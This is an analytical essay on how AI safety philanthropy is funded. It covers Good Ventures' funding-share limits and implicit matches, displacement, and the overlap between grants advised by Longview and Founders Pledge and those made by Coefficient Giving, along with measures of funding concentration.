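Many established grantees limit the share of their income that any one funder may supply, which gives advisors a financial reason to favour them. If Good Ventures has reached a grantee's limit, it can't give more until someone else does. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, in which each outside dollar lets Good Ventures give about one more. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered grantees a formal one-to-one match to encourage them to find other donors.

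The size of the match depends on the limit. If Good Ventures gives *G* and everyone else gives *D*, Good Ventures' share is *G*/(*G* + *D*). If that share can't exceed a limit *s*, then *G* can't exceed *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*), so each extra outside dollar lets Good Ventures give another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars.

| Limit on one funder | Unlocked by each outside dollar | Total new money |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
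| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $5.00 |

A group with a 50% limit on Good Ventures' share of its budget and $3 million from other donors can take $3 million from Good Ventures. If a new donor adds $1 million, Good Ventures can give $4 million, and the budget grows from $6 million to $8 million. A higher limit allows a bigger match, so a new donation lets Good Ventures add the most at the groups most willing to depend on one funder.

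An organisation that Good Ventures won't fund can't offer donors this match. At a 50% limit, a donor's dollar gives the established grantee $2 to spend and the other organisation $1, so the other organisation must do twice as much good per dollar to compete. At a 40% limit, it must do 1.67 times as much. An advisor with no bias towards familiar names could therefore still recommend the established grantee over one that does somewhat more good per dollar.

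This calculation treats Good Ventures' dollar as free, although Good Ventures could have spent it on something else. GiveWell dealt with a similar problem in its global health research. In an example from its *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 and causes a government to spend another $5,000, saving 1,000 lives in total. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell therefore credits the charity with 750 lives, at a cost of about $6.67 each.

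The same subtraction can change which AI safety group an advisor should recommend. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal AI grant, the last one it thinks worth making, does one unit of good per dollar. An established grantee with a 50% limit does 1.2 units per dollar, and a group that Good Ventures has declined does 2. Each outside dollar given to the established grantee unlocks one from Good Ventures, and together they do 2.4 units of good, which makes the established grantee look better. But the unlocked dollar would have done one unit elsewhere. Subtracting that leaves 1.4 units, less than the 2 that the outside dollar would do at the declined group.

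The simple count is closer to the truth if Good Ventures' money would otherwise have sat unspent because nobody had time to find a use for it. The shortage of grantmakers therefore makes the match more valuable and strengthens the case for established grantees. But Good Ventures would probably still spend the money eventually, so the donor could not count its full value.

It is also unclear who deserves the credit, since Coefficient could just as well say that Good Ventures' dollar attracted the new donor's. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor.

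The match fails altogether if something other than the share limit restricts Good Ventures' giving. If Good Ventures supplies 30% of a group's income under a 50% limit, it already has room to give more. It may think the group has enough money, or have nobody free to investigate a larger grant. The group may be unable to hire any faster. Or another outside donor may have been about to give the same amount, in which case the new donor brings in no matching money that the group wouldn't have received anyway.

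Some organisations limit how much they accept from a class of donors, and new donors may belong to that class. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, accepts money from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, but keeps it below half of its funding, according to Barnes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. An Anthropic employee's gift to METR therefore counts towards that limit. If many of her colleagues also give, METR may need a dollar from Coefficient or another outside source before it can accept another dollar from them.

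If the donor who gave $1 million stops giving, a group with a 50% limit may also have to turn down the matching $1 million from Good Ventures.

### When new money replaces old

A gift can also lead another funder to give less. According to GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), a global health grant might displace money that a government had planned to spend, or it might make other funders keener to join in.

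Suppose an AI safety group without a share limit needs $10 million, and Good Ventures intends to cover whatever other donors don't. If a new donor gives $2 million, Good Ventures gives $8 million instead of $10 million and spends the other $2 million on its next-best grant. The group still gets $10 million. The new donor has in effect funded Good Ventures' next-best grant, possibly without knowing what it is.

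Partial displacement is probably more common. If Good Ventures withdraws a fraction *d* of a dollar for each new dollar donated, it can move that money to its marginal grant, which does one unit of good per dollar. If the group does *g* units per dollar, each dollar donated then achieves (1 − *d*) × *g* + *d* units. For a group that does three units per dollar, the result is three units with no displacement, two if half the money is displaced, and only one if all of it is, in which case the donor gains nothing from having chosen such a good group.

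Displacement matters less among funders who want the same things. In a study of how charities raise money for one another, Founders Pledge modelled a community of funders who all try to do the most good and agree about cost-effectiveness. Each can be fairly content for another to spend the displaced money. A donor who disagrees with Good Ventures has more reason to worry about displacement. She might support a research group because it studies AI and unemployment, and Good Ventures might then move the money it would have given that group to research on loss of control.

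Advisors can avoid some of this by asking other funders about their plans, as Longview's staff do when they consider what would happen without a grant. But plans change quickly, and funders don't always talk to each other. Lewars (2026) notes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that two grantmakers sometimes unintentionally make large grants to the same organisation. A donor can learn a lot by asking the grantee what share of its income comes from its largest funder, whether that share is capped, and how much that funder would give if the donor gave nothing.

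### Is outside money worth two to five times as much?

Coefficient estimated that a dollar of AI grants from outside donors can do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures declines some grants, grantees need more varied funders, Coefficient has blind spots, and the field is short of money overall.

Only the first two reasons can do much to support the figure. A general lack of money makes the next dollar more valuable whether it comes from Good Ventures or an outsider, so it doesn't explain why one would be worth more than the other. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risk as to AI safety, which is a reason to give to AI safety but not a reason for any particular donor to do so. Blind spots also can't explain why Coefficient's own recommendations would be so good, since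 it can't recommend a grant it has overlooked.

Share limits, which reflect the need for varied funders, could explain part of the range. If a group has a 50% limit, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to add a dollar. Counting both dollars, the donor's dollar is worth twice as much as a dollar of Good Ventures' marginal grant if the group is as good as that grant, and five times as much if the group is 2.5 times as good. If the advisor subtracts what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its dollar, the group must be 1.5 times as good to reach twice the value and three times as good to reach five times. Coefficient doesn't say which method it used. Other benefits of a varied funding base, such as a conservative group's credibility with conservatives, would add to the value of the match but are harder to quantify.

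Grants that Good Ventures declines can be exceptional even without a match. If it refuses a whole category, even the best groups in that category may lack funding, and an outside donor can choose among them. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours saw this when he recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, he guessed that groups in categories Good Ventures had stopped funding, or didn't fully fund, could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He estimated the standard for winning a grant was 1.5 to 3 times higher for them than for other groups. Where Good Ventures did fund a group, he thought an outside donor could do only "somewhat" better than Good Ventures by diversifying the group's income.

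Todd's estimate overlaps with the lower part of Coefficient's range, which gives that range some support. It also suggests that most of the advantage comes from the grants Good Ventures declines. A new donor who takes the claim seriously should therefore ask for more of those grants and give less weight to chances to top up established grantees. Still, Todd based his estimate on one grant round, a year before Coefficient published its figure, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

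Advisors do recommend groups that don't fit a major funder's preferences. Coefficient and Longview had both endorsed Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and were pitching it to their donors. Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought didn't fit its preferences, as the group's leader explained in *Forethought has room for more funding*. Despite the endorsements, Forethought relied on private donors who understood its unusual work, and they weren't giving enough to fill its funding gap easily. According to Coefficient's staff, outside donors were turning down most of its recommendations on catastrophic risks in late 2024, although together they still often funded the groups it recommended.

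Coefficient's own example, conservative groups that work on AI policy, is weaker than it looks. In late 2024 its policy staff thought good conservative projects in the field were scarcer than donors willing to fund them. If that was still true a year later, another donor would have added little unless someone started more groups.

Readers could check the claim if Coefficient published the grants it recommended to outside donors over some period, the last few AI grants that Good Ventures agreed to make, and its own estimates for both. Coefficient would also need to explain how it counted matches and displacement. Readers could then see whether the fives were mostly declined grants and the twos mostly top-ups. In a stronger test, people who hadn't recommended any of the grants would rate the results later, without knowing which funder had paid.

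Coefficient may not have precise estimates to publish, since AI safety grantmakers seldom rely on full calculations. Some comparison should still be possible. In the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a Longview staff member wrote that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it looks for grants for the marginal donor.

The ratio will also have changed since October 2025. Coefficient expects to spend more than twice as much on AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. Outside money has a bigger advantage if this increase has made Good Ventures' marginal grant weaker, but a smaller one if new donors have already filled the best gaps. The old ratio is a poor guide for an Anthropic employee who can first sell shares in the spring of 2027.

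Even if the claim is right, it doesn't follow that Coefficient should choose the grants. Jack Lewars, who runs an independent advisory business and acknowledges his conflict of interest, quotes the same figure to argue for building several more large funders. He says they could pay for things Coefficient can't or won't support and disagree with it on close decisions.

### New organisations with old priorities

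Coefficient, like Longview, recruits founders to fill the gaps it has identified. Muehlhauser wanted, for example, a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety work, more outside auditors, and better ways to check that companies or countries are keeping an agreement. He expected most of his team's new staff time to go into planning and projects like these.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to apply to Project Tailwind, its programme for starting ambitious AI safety organisations. It is also looking for founders through talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and direct approaches, according to its *About Project Tailwind*. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch it, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand.

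Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* invites founders to pitch a better idea than those on Coefficient's list, but Coefficient automatically filters out any proposal that isn't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A hardware engineer who has never met anyone in AI safety could win support for a new way to secure data centres, but not for a plan to help people who lose their jobs to AI. So the programme may bring in many new people and methods while keeping Coefficient's view of which problem matters most.

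Resolution is the largest example so far of a new organisation with money from the incumbent. It started in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving to do rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The next month it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

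Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown some success. If it then wanted Coefficient's $160 million to be no more than half of its funding, it would have to raise at least another $160 million elsewhere. New donors from Anthropic would be obvious people to ask, and an advisor would have a strong argument for recommending Resolution to them.

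Coefficient Giving says that it is building up organisations partly so that they can use the new philanthropic money it expects well. This is prudent, because a research group can't hire 50 good people within a month of a donor selling her shares. But it also means that an established funder is deciding now which organisations will be large, well run and in need of a second funder when the new donors arrive.

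A list of the groups those donors support may not show whether they are funding new priorities. Resolution was a new organisation in June and an established grantee in July, but it works on technical AI safety, which Coefficient has funded for years. Another donor who had funded it first would have brought in a new grantee but not a new priority. A donor can also fund a new priority through an established grantee. For example, a donor who is worried about jobs could pay Epoch AI for research on unemployment, a problem that matters more to her than to Good Ventures.

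Longview's support for research on digital minds differs more from the incumbent funder's priorities, because Good Ventures had withdrawn from that subject by the time Todd wrote. Forethought is an intermediate case. A donor who gives to it is supporting work that Good Ventures has declined to fund, but she may have heard of it from Coefficient and be relying on Coefficient's judgment that the work is good. To tell how much of her decision came from existing funders, one would need to know which problem she wanted to solve, who persuaded her that this group could help, and who had funded it before.

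## How far advised grants overlap with the incumbent's

Between January 2023 and July 2026, 24 organisations received publicly recorded AI grants from Longview or Founders Pledge. Coefficient had already funded at least nine of them, and those nine received 71% of the $8.7 million granted. The advisors direct far more money than this, most of it privately, so these grants are only a small and probably unusual part of their work.

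### Which grants the records name

Longview published the recipients of its public fund's grants but keeps most of its larger grants private. Some of the private grants still become public because American charities must list in their tax returns the domestic organisations to which they give more than $5,000. The directory page *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* lists 20 such grants, but its dates are a year late. The five grants it dates to 2025 appear in the 2024 return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, so the 15 it dates to 2026 are almost certainly from 2025.

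The public fund's report covers $733,000 for six European civil society groups without naming them, and the 2024 return also helps identify them. Three grants in the return, worth $288,843, were for AI governance in Europe and are probably part of that sum. They went to Rethink Priorities, the AI Objectives Institute and the Players Philanthropy Fund, which receives money on behalf of other people's projects. The return also lists another $892,714 for unnamed recipients in Europe.

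Founders Pledge publishes the recipients and amounts of its fund's grants. Seven from 2025 and five from 2026 concern AI.

The comparison with Coefficient follows these rules:

- It includes only AI grants with a named recipient and an amount. It leaves out grants that were purely for nuclear or biological risks, and money paid to the Players Philanthropy Fund, whose final recipient is unknown.
- A grantee counts as established if Coefficient had funded it for any purpose before the advisor's first AI grant. A grant to a parent organisation counts. For universities, only a grant to the same centre or laboratory counts.
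- The purpose is the same if both funders paid for the same programme or for general running costs.
- If a tax return and a fund report seem to describe the same grant, it counts once, at the report's figure.

"Not established" in the table means that no earlier grant from Coefficient is known. It doesn't mean that Coefficient never funded the group.

| Grantee | First advised AI grant | Advised total | Coefficient had funded it by | Same purpose? |
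|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Longview, 2024 | $1,750,000 | 2022 | Yes |
| RAND | Longview, 2025 | $1,300,000 | 2023 | Unclear |
| MATS | Longview, 2025 | $1,052,000 | 2022 | Yes |
| Rethink Priorities | Longview, 2024 | $622,983 | 2022 | Unclear |
| FAR.AI | Longview, 2023 | $600,000 | 2022 | No |
| METR | Longview, 2023 | $393,000 | 2022, through its parent | Yes |
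| Center for a New American Security | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $250,000 | 2022 | No |
| Institute for Progress | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $150,000 | 2022 | No |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Longview, 2023 | $70,000 | 2016 | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $140,000 | Funded, order unclear | No |
| Tarbell Center | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $100,000 | Funded, order unclear | Unclear |
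| Foundation for Secure AI | Longview, 2025 | $400,000 | Not established | – |
| Neuromatch | Longview, 2025 | $310,000 | Not established | – |
| Future Matters | Founders Pledge, 2026 | $301,600 | Not established | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Longview, 2024 | $250,000 | Not established | – |
| University of Pennsylvania | Longview, 2025 | $240,000 | Not established | – |
| INHR | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $200,000 | Not established | – |
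| Apart Research | Founders Pledge, 2026 | $200,000 | Not established | – |
| Harvard interpretability group | Longview, 2023 | $110,000 | Not established | – |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $100,000 | Not established | – |
| EvalEval Coalition | Founders Pledge, 2026 | $63,000 | Not established | – |
| Brookings and Hoover | Founders Pledge, 2025 | $50,000 | Not established | – |
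| AI Objectives Institute | Longview, 2024 | $18,843 | Not established | – |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Longview, 2025 | $10,000 | Not established | – |

The totals for FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience include later Founders Pledge grants of $500,000 and $100,000, respectively. Founders Pledge also lists the Center for Responsible Innovation as a grantee but gives no amount, so the two advisors share at least three AI grantees.

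### How much overlaps

The nine established grantees make up 38% of the list by number. Their share of the money is nearly twice as high because they received the biggest grants. Horizon, RAND and MATS account for 47% of the money, and Coefficient had funded all three.

Longview's grants overlapped more with the incumbent's than Founders Pledge's did. Half of Longview's 14 grantees were established, and they received 81% of its money. Three of Founders Pledge's 12 grantees were established, and they received 42% of its money, with more than half of that going to FAR.AI. If Coefficient's grants to the Tarbell Center and the Institute for Security and Technology also came before Founders Pledge's, then five of the 12 were established, and they received 53% of the money.

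These figures are minimums because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant, and an unpublished earlier grant to any group in the lower part of the table would raise the overlap. Counting other incumbents also raises it slightly. Jaan Tallinn gave to Apart Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, before Founders Pledge funded either. With those two Founders Pledge grants included, about 75% of the money went to groups that Coefficient or Tallinn had funded earlier.

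Advisors and the incumbent can fund the same organisation for different projects. About 38% of all the money went to established grantees for clearly the same purpose. In a typical case, Longview paid to expand MATS, a training programme that Coefficient already supported. Another 12% went to established grantees for different work. For example, Coefficient had funded the Center for a New American Security for AI governance research in Washington, while Founders Pledge paid for the center's talks with Asian experts.

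The purpose of the remaining 22% is unclear. Longview gave RAND general support, which RAND could have spent on almost any of its work. Rethink Priorities has hosted other groups' projects, so money listed under its name on a tax return may not have gone to its own researchers.

### Who came first

Coefficient funded the group first in all nine cases, sometimes by years. It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million in 2016. Longview's public fund gave the centre $70,000 in January 2023, citing its strong record of training alignment researchers. Longview also cited a track record when it funded Rethink Priorities in the same round. Neither explanation mentioned Coefficient's earlier support, and Longview may have reached its view without it. But Coefficient's money had helped pay for the record that impressed Longview.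 An advisor can therefore judge groups on their merits and still favour those an incumbent chose years ago.

METR is harder to classify. It began as an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient funded in 2022. Longview recommended $220,000 for the project in August 2023, according to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023). The project was new and needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months. It later became a separate organisation. If METR is counted separately from the Alignment Research Center, Longview may have funded it before Coefficient did, and the overlap falls to eight organisations and 67% of the money. No other group in the table is known to have received an advisor's money before Coefficient's.

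Overlap does occur with other funders. Tallinn gave the research nonprofit Atlas Computing $795,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, and Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists a $100,000 grant to the same group in May 2025. Tallinn chose his grant through the fund's own process, which doesn't depend on any of the three advisors.

Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge have both funded the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, but for different projects. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants up to mid-2025, includes $240,597 to the institute for work on chip export controls. Founders Pledge gave the institute $140,000 in 2025 to plan talks between the United States and China on highly advanced AI. It is unclear which grant came first.

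### Where the advisors went elsewhere

The best evidence of a difference in priorities is Longview's $240,000 grant to the University of Pennsylvania. It pays for a fellowship to develop neuroscientific methods for assessing AI systems, which appears to be part of Longview's work on digital minds, a subject Good Ventures had withdrawn from. Longview's $403,983 grant to Rethink Priorities in 2025, for research on AI systems, may also have been for digital minds. If so, counting shared organisations overstates how similar Longview was to Coefficient. Together the two grants make up about a tenth of Longview's money in the table.

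Founders Pledge's grants overlapped less with Coefficient's, with at least 47% of its money going to groups that have no known Coefficient grant. Three of these groups, INHR, the Arms Control Negotiation Academy and the Brookings and Hoover partnership, work on diplomacy or arms control. Founders Pledge had long favoured diplomacy for its own reasons, so it appears to have chosen these three independently.

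Some groups in the table may never have received money from Coefficient. The most likely include the EvalEval Coalition and Neuromatch, which used Longview's money to train early-career AI safety researchers. The largest candidate is the Foundation for Secure AI, with $400,000. A Coefficient grantmaker could check in minutes using its internal records, including rejected applications. A grant to a group that Coefficient had rejected would be much better evidence of independent judgment than a grant to one it had never heard of.

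The advisors' public lists also omit many groups that Coefficient supports. Good Ventures lists $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact in June 2025, nearly three times the combined value of the grants in the table, and smaller grants to ML4Good and Successif. Neither Longview nor Founders Pledge's fund names any of the three as an AI grantee. The advisors therefore don't copy Coefficient's whole list, though they might avoid a group because Coefficient has already funded it generously.

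### How much overlap to expect anyway

Even an advisor who never spoke to Coefficient's staff would often pick groups that Coefficient funds. Coefficient makes far more AI safety grants than either advisor and has funded the field for a decade. Most groups large enough to use $1 million have probably applied to it. Larger grants are therefore likely to overlap more with Coefficient's, whatever the advisor thinks of Coefficient.

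Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a rough idea of this effect. The fund has its own recommenders, and in one round they directed money to seven of the 24 groups in the table. Coefficient had already funded four of the seven: MATS, METR, FAR.AI and Rethink Priorities. So people using a separate process also chose some of the same groups.

A proper test would apply the table's rules to all of Tallinn's grants and compare the results. If 70% of Tallinn's money also went to Coefficient's earlier grantees, the advisors' 71% would mainly reflect how small the field is. If the figure were 40%, the advisors' links to Coefficient would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison would need to allow for the size and date of the grants, since large recent grants are more likely to go to a group that Coefficient already knows.

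### What the records leave out

The AI grants with named recipients in Longview's tax return for 2025 total about $5.5 million, or roughly 9% of what it directed to AI safety that year. A single Coefficient grant to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative was almost as large, at $5.4 million. The tax returns therefore cover only a small share of the AI safety funding directed even by Longview, which provides three-quarters of the money in the table.

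Longview's returns may include some grants from the private Frontier AI Fund, which paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months. But all the American AI grants in the 2024 and 2025 returns add up to only about half of that, so even if every one came from the fund, the rest of its money must have gone abroad or through some other route. The largest omission from the returns is money that donors pay directly from their own foundations and donor-advised funds.

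It is hard to tell whether the private grants overlap more than the public ones or less. Longview chose its public grants partly because the projects would benefit from having many donors, which favours groups that already have one large funder. The riskier projects in Longview's private funds may include more groups that Coefficient doesn't support. But a donor with $5 million to give needs a recipient that can spend it, and Coefficient has funded most such recipients.

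Founders Pledge's tax return has the opposite problem, because it includes grants that its researchers may have had nothing to do with. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists $1,096,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $584,000 for MATS and $184,000 for METR. Eighteen of the entries, worth about $6.8 million, match the amounts of Tallinn's grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, or the final instalments of those grants. Some match only when several projects are added together. The $520,000 for Rethink Priorities equals the sum of Tallinn's payments for four projects that used it as their receiving charity. Counting every entry as Founders Pledge's own choice would make it seem a much bigger AI safety funder than its own fund suggests, and one that often chooses established grantees.

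So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that Tallinn gave the money through an account at Founders Pledge after the Survival and Flourishing Fund had chosen the recipients. The table leaves this money out because counting it as Founders Pledge's advice would credit the wrong people with the decisions. Tallinn's grants in that round also included $522,000 for Longview's general support, so a second incumbent helps pay for Longview's work.

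The table also omits Coefficient's advice to outside donors. Coefficient's staff had investigated whatever they recommended, so grants made on their advice reflect Coefficient's judgment even where Good Ventures had declined to fund the recipient. A comparison based on past grants would count that recipient as new.

The records also don't show which recommendations donors turned down. Suppose Longview recommends ten groups, five of them established, and a donor funds only the established five because they are familiar. The overlap is 100%, even though half of the recommendations were for other groups. A donor could also fund only the unfamiliar groups, which would make Longview look more adventurous than it was. To distinguish its advice from donors' choices, Longview would have to publish what share of its recommendations, and of the resulting grants, went to established groups.

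Some donors choose an advisor because they already agree with it. An Anthropic employee who has admired METR for years may go to Longview, receive a recommendation for METR and accept it. If she would have given METR the same amount without Longview, her gift counts towards the overlap even though the advice changed nothing. To show that Longview influenced her, a researcher would need to know what she planned to fund beforehand, and could, for instance, compare a list she wrote before her first meeting with her grants a year later.

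### How concentrated is the funding?

The overlap also affects how one should measure the concentration of AI safety funding. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of every funder's squared share. If the shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The index is 1 if one funder provides all the money and 0.1 if ten funders provide equal amounts. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18. AI safety grants aren't a market in the same sense, but the threshold gives an idea of scale.

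The estimates for the field's funders add up to about $554 million in 2025 and $1,793 million in 2026, assuming the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives $10 million each year. Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% to 56%. With every funder counted separately, the concentration index falls from 0.54 to 0.37, equivalent to a field of 1.8 equal funders in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026.

This count treats Longview as entirely independent of Coefficient. Treating the two as one source of judgment raises the index to 0.70 in 2025 and 0.59 in 2026. Combining two funders with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. But combining them assumes that Longview allocates its money according to Coefficient's judgment, which is the point in dispute, so the higher figures can't serve as evidence for it.

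The overlap gives a rough way to choose a point in between. About 81% of Longview's money in the table went to established grantees, and 50% went to established grantees for clearly the same purpose. The table below moves those proportions of Longview's money into Coefficient's share.

| Longview money counted with Coefficient's | Index, 2025 | Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 50% (established grantee, same purpose) | 0.61 | 0.46 |
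| 81% (any established grantee) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The 81% row is probably too high, since it includes new projects at old grantees and choices Longview would have made without Coefficient. Even the 50% row treats every shared choice as if the two teams had not judged independently, although both could conclude on their own that MATS trains good researchers. The private grants could change either proportion. For 2026, 0.4 to 0.5 seems the most reasonable guess. Founders Pledge's AI grants are too small to affect the result.

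The figures for 2026 also depend on an extrapolation of Longview's spending. Longview's independence affects the index less if it directs less money to AI safety. At $200 million instead of $350 million, the index is 0.41 with the two organisations separate and 0.56 with them combined.

Funding becomes less concentrated in 2026 in every row. If Longview is independent, its growth contributes to the decrease by spreading the money among more decision-makers. If it shares Coefficient's judgment, the whole decrease comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose own staff choose its grants. Without the foundation, the combined index would rise from 0.70 in 2025 to 0.77 in 2026.

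## Whether shared advice costs the field diversity

In the small public sample of advised grants, 71% of the money went to groups that Coefficient had already funded. That does no harm if donors would have chosen the same groups without help, or if the alternatives were poor. Anyone who says that the advisors cost AI safety its diversity has to show four things:

1. New donors rely on a few advisors.
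2. The advice carries Coefficient's priorities.
3. Without the advice, donors would fund different things.
4. Those things would be worth funding.

Shared advice may redirect only a small part of what new donors give. Suppose donors follow advice with half their money, half of that advice repeats Coefficient's priorities, half of those gifts would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and half of the alternatives were worth funding. Shared advice would then divert one-sixteenth of the new money, or about 6%, from alternatives worth funding. If new donors gave AI safety $4 billion a year, that would still be $250 million, more than most of the field's funders expect to spend in 2026.

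### How far new donors rely on the advisors

Berger thinks people in Silicon Valley overrate Coefficient's importance. On 9 July 2026, at a public discussion transcribed in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said he expected new donors to defer somewhat to organisations like his, but "well under 50 percent". Roughly half the money belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, which would make its own decisions. He expected some of the other donors to listen some of the time and others not to listen at all.

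That estimate is compatible with heavy reliance among individual donors. If the OpenAI Foundation has half the money and the owners of another quarter follow Coefficient's advice, that advice guides 25% of all the money but 50% of the money held by individuals. Berger was also talking about all causes, and a donor who would never ask Coefficient about universities or cancer research might well ask it about AI safety.

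Estimates for 2026 suggest that advisors matter a great deal in this field. AI safety funders other than Coefficient expect to spend about $793 million. Longview directs 44% of that and the OpenAI Foundation 32%. Without the foundation, Longview's share is 64% if it moves $350 million this year, or about half if it moves $200 million. The true share is lower, because these totals leave out donors who give directly to research groups without consulting anyone.

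Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has criticised large-scale philanthropy for years, told the same audience why donors might want an advisor. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but they can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation like Coefficient can make all three possible, and Reich hoped many would do it. He sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it, so he isn't a complete outsider.

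Anthropic's employees also have social ties to the advisors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But they were a tiny part of a workforce of thousands, and three were recruiters.

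Individual AI safety donors probably often rely on advisors, but they don't always take the advice. In late 2024, Coefficient's outside donors were declining most of its recommendations on catastrophic risks.

### Whether the advice carries Coefficient's priorities

The advisors agree most about which problem to work on. All three start from catastrophic risk and use similar criteria to choose causes. They differ more over which work to fund. Longview supports research on digital minds, and Founders Pledge has favoured diplomacy.

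In its March article, Transformer described a risk of "group think". It argued that AI safety would probably not exist in its current form if effective altruists hadn't judged it important, tractable and neglected. Many people at the organisations that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with Anthropic's own employees. If those employees give the monitors billions of dollars, that worldview will become even more prominent.

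Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder, and Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center. Transformer disclosed both. To Coefficient's credit, a publication it funds could print the criticism. But Coefficient also funds Asterisk, so two of the main public discussions of its influence appeared in outlets that depend partly on its money.

Transformer's argument is only partly about advice. If Anthropic's employees and the people who monitor the company already think alike, the employees might fund the same groups even without an advisor.

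### A group that Coefficient turned down

PauseAI US organises volunteers and lobbies for a worldwide pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, makes the harshest version of the complaint. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She now believes its staff did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She had written earlier, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons".

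Coefficient has ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Moskovitz was an early investor. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The couple no longer gains privately from the stake, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

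None of this shows why Open Philanthropy refused. As one commenter on Elmore's post pointed out, a refusal can mean anything from strong opposition to a narrow decision against funding. In its statement to Transformer, Coefficient described its work with outside donors but didn't address the accusation.

Coefficient's staff had answered similar complaints in late 2024. They wrote that people can't tell from a refusal alone why it was made, and that most of the guesses they had seen were wrong. They also said that AI companies need substantial regulation and that several grantees regularly criticise those companies. They added that most of their AI money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge because they were unsure which specific policies would help.

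That last point offers an explanation unrelated to Anthropic's interests, since PauseAI US campaigns for one specific policy. But donors could also absorb caution about advocacy from Coefficient without noticing. Whether the motive was that caution or loyalty to Anthropic, a donor who looked only at what Coefficient funds would not find PauseAI US.

The group survived the refusal. Elmore says that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support it, and Manifund's *PauseAI US* records a single donation of $90,000. She considers its funding more varied and robust than that of most charities that depend on Coefficient. The group is still tiny, with three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, about a quarter of Coefficient's average AI safety grant.

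### What donors would do without the advice

Without advice, some donors would give nothing for years. Americans hold more than $300 billion in donor-advised funds, according to Allardice and Goldberg. About a quarter of that leaves the accounts each year, but a substantial part of that money only moves to another donor-advised fund. Private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets annually, but no such rule covers these accounts. Most providers charge fees on the balance, so they earn less when donors give. Goldberg's organization, Founders Pledge, sells nothing to donors but depends on their wanting its help, so Goldberg has an interest in this diagnosis.

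Berger is less worried, and told the audience in July that he understood the average payout to be around 20% a year, far above the foundations' 5%. Reich replied that the average hides idle accounts because providers don't publish figures for each account. If one donor pays out half her account and another with the same balance pays out nothing, the average is 25%. Reich expected young, busy Anthropic employees to be tempted to leave their money in the accounts while they learned about philanthropy.

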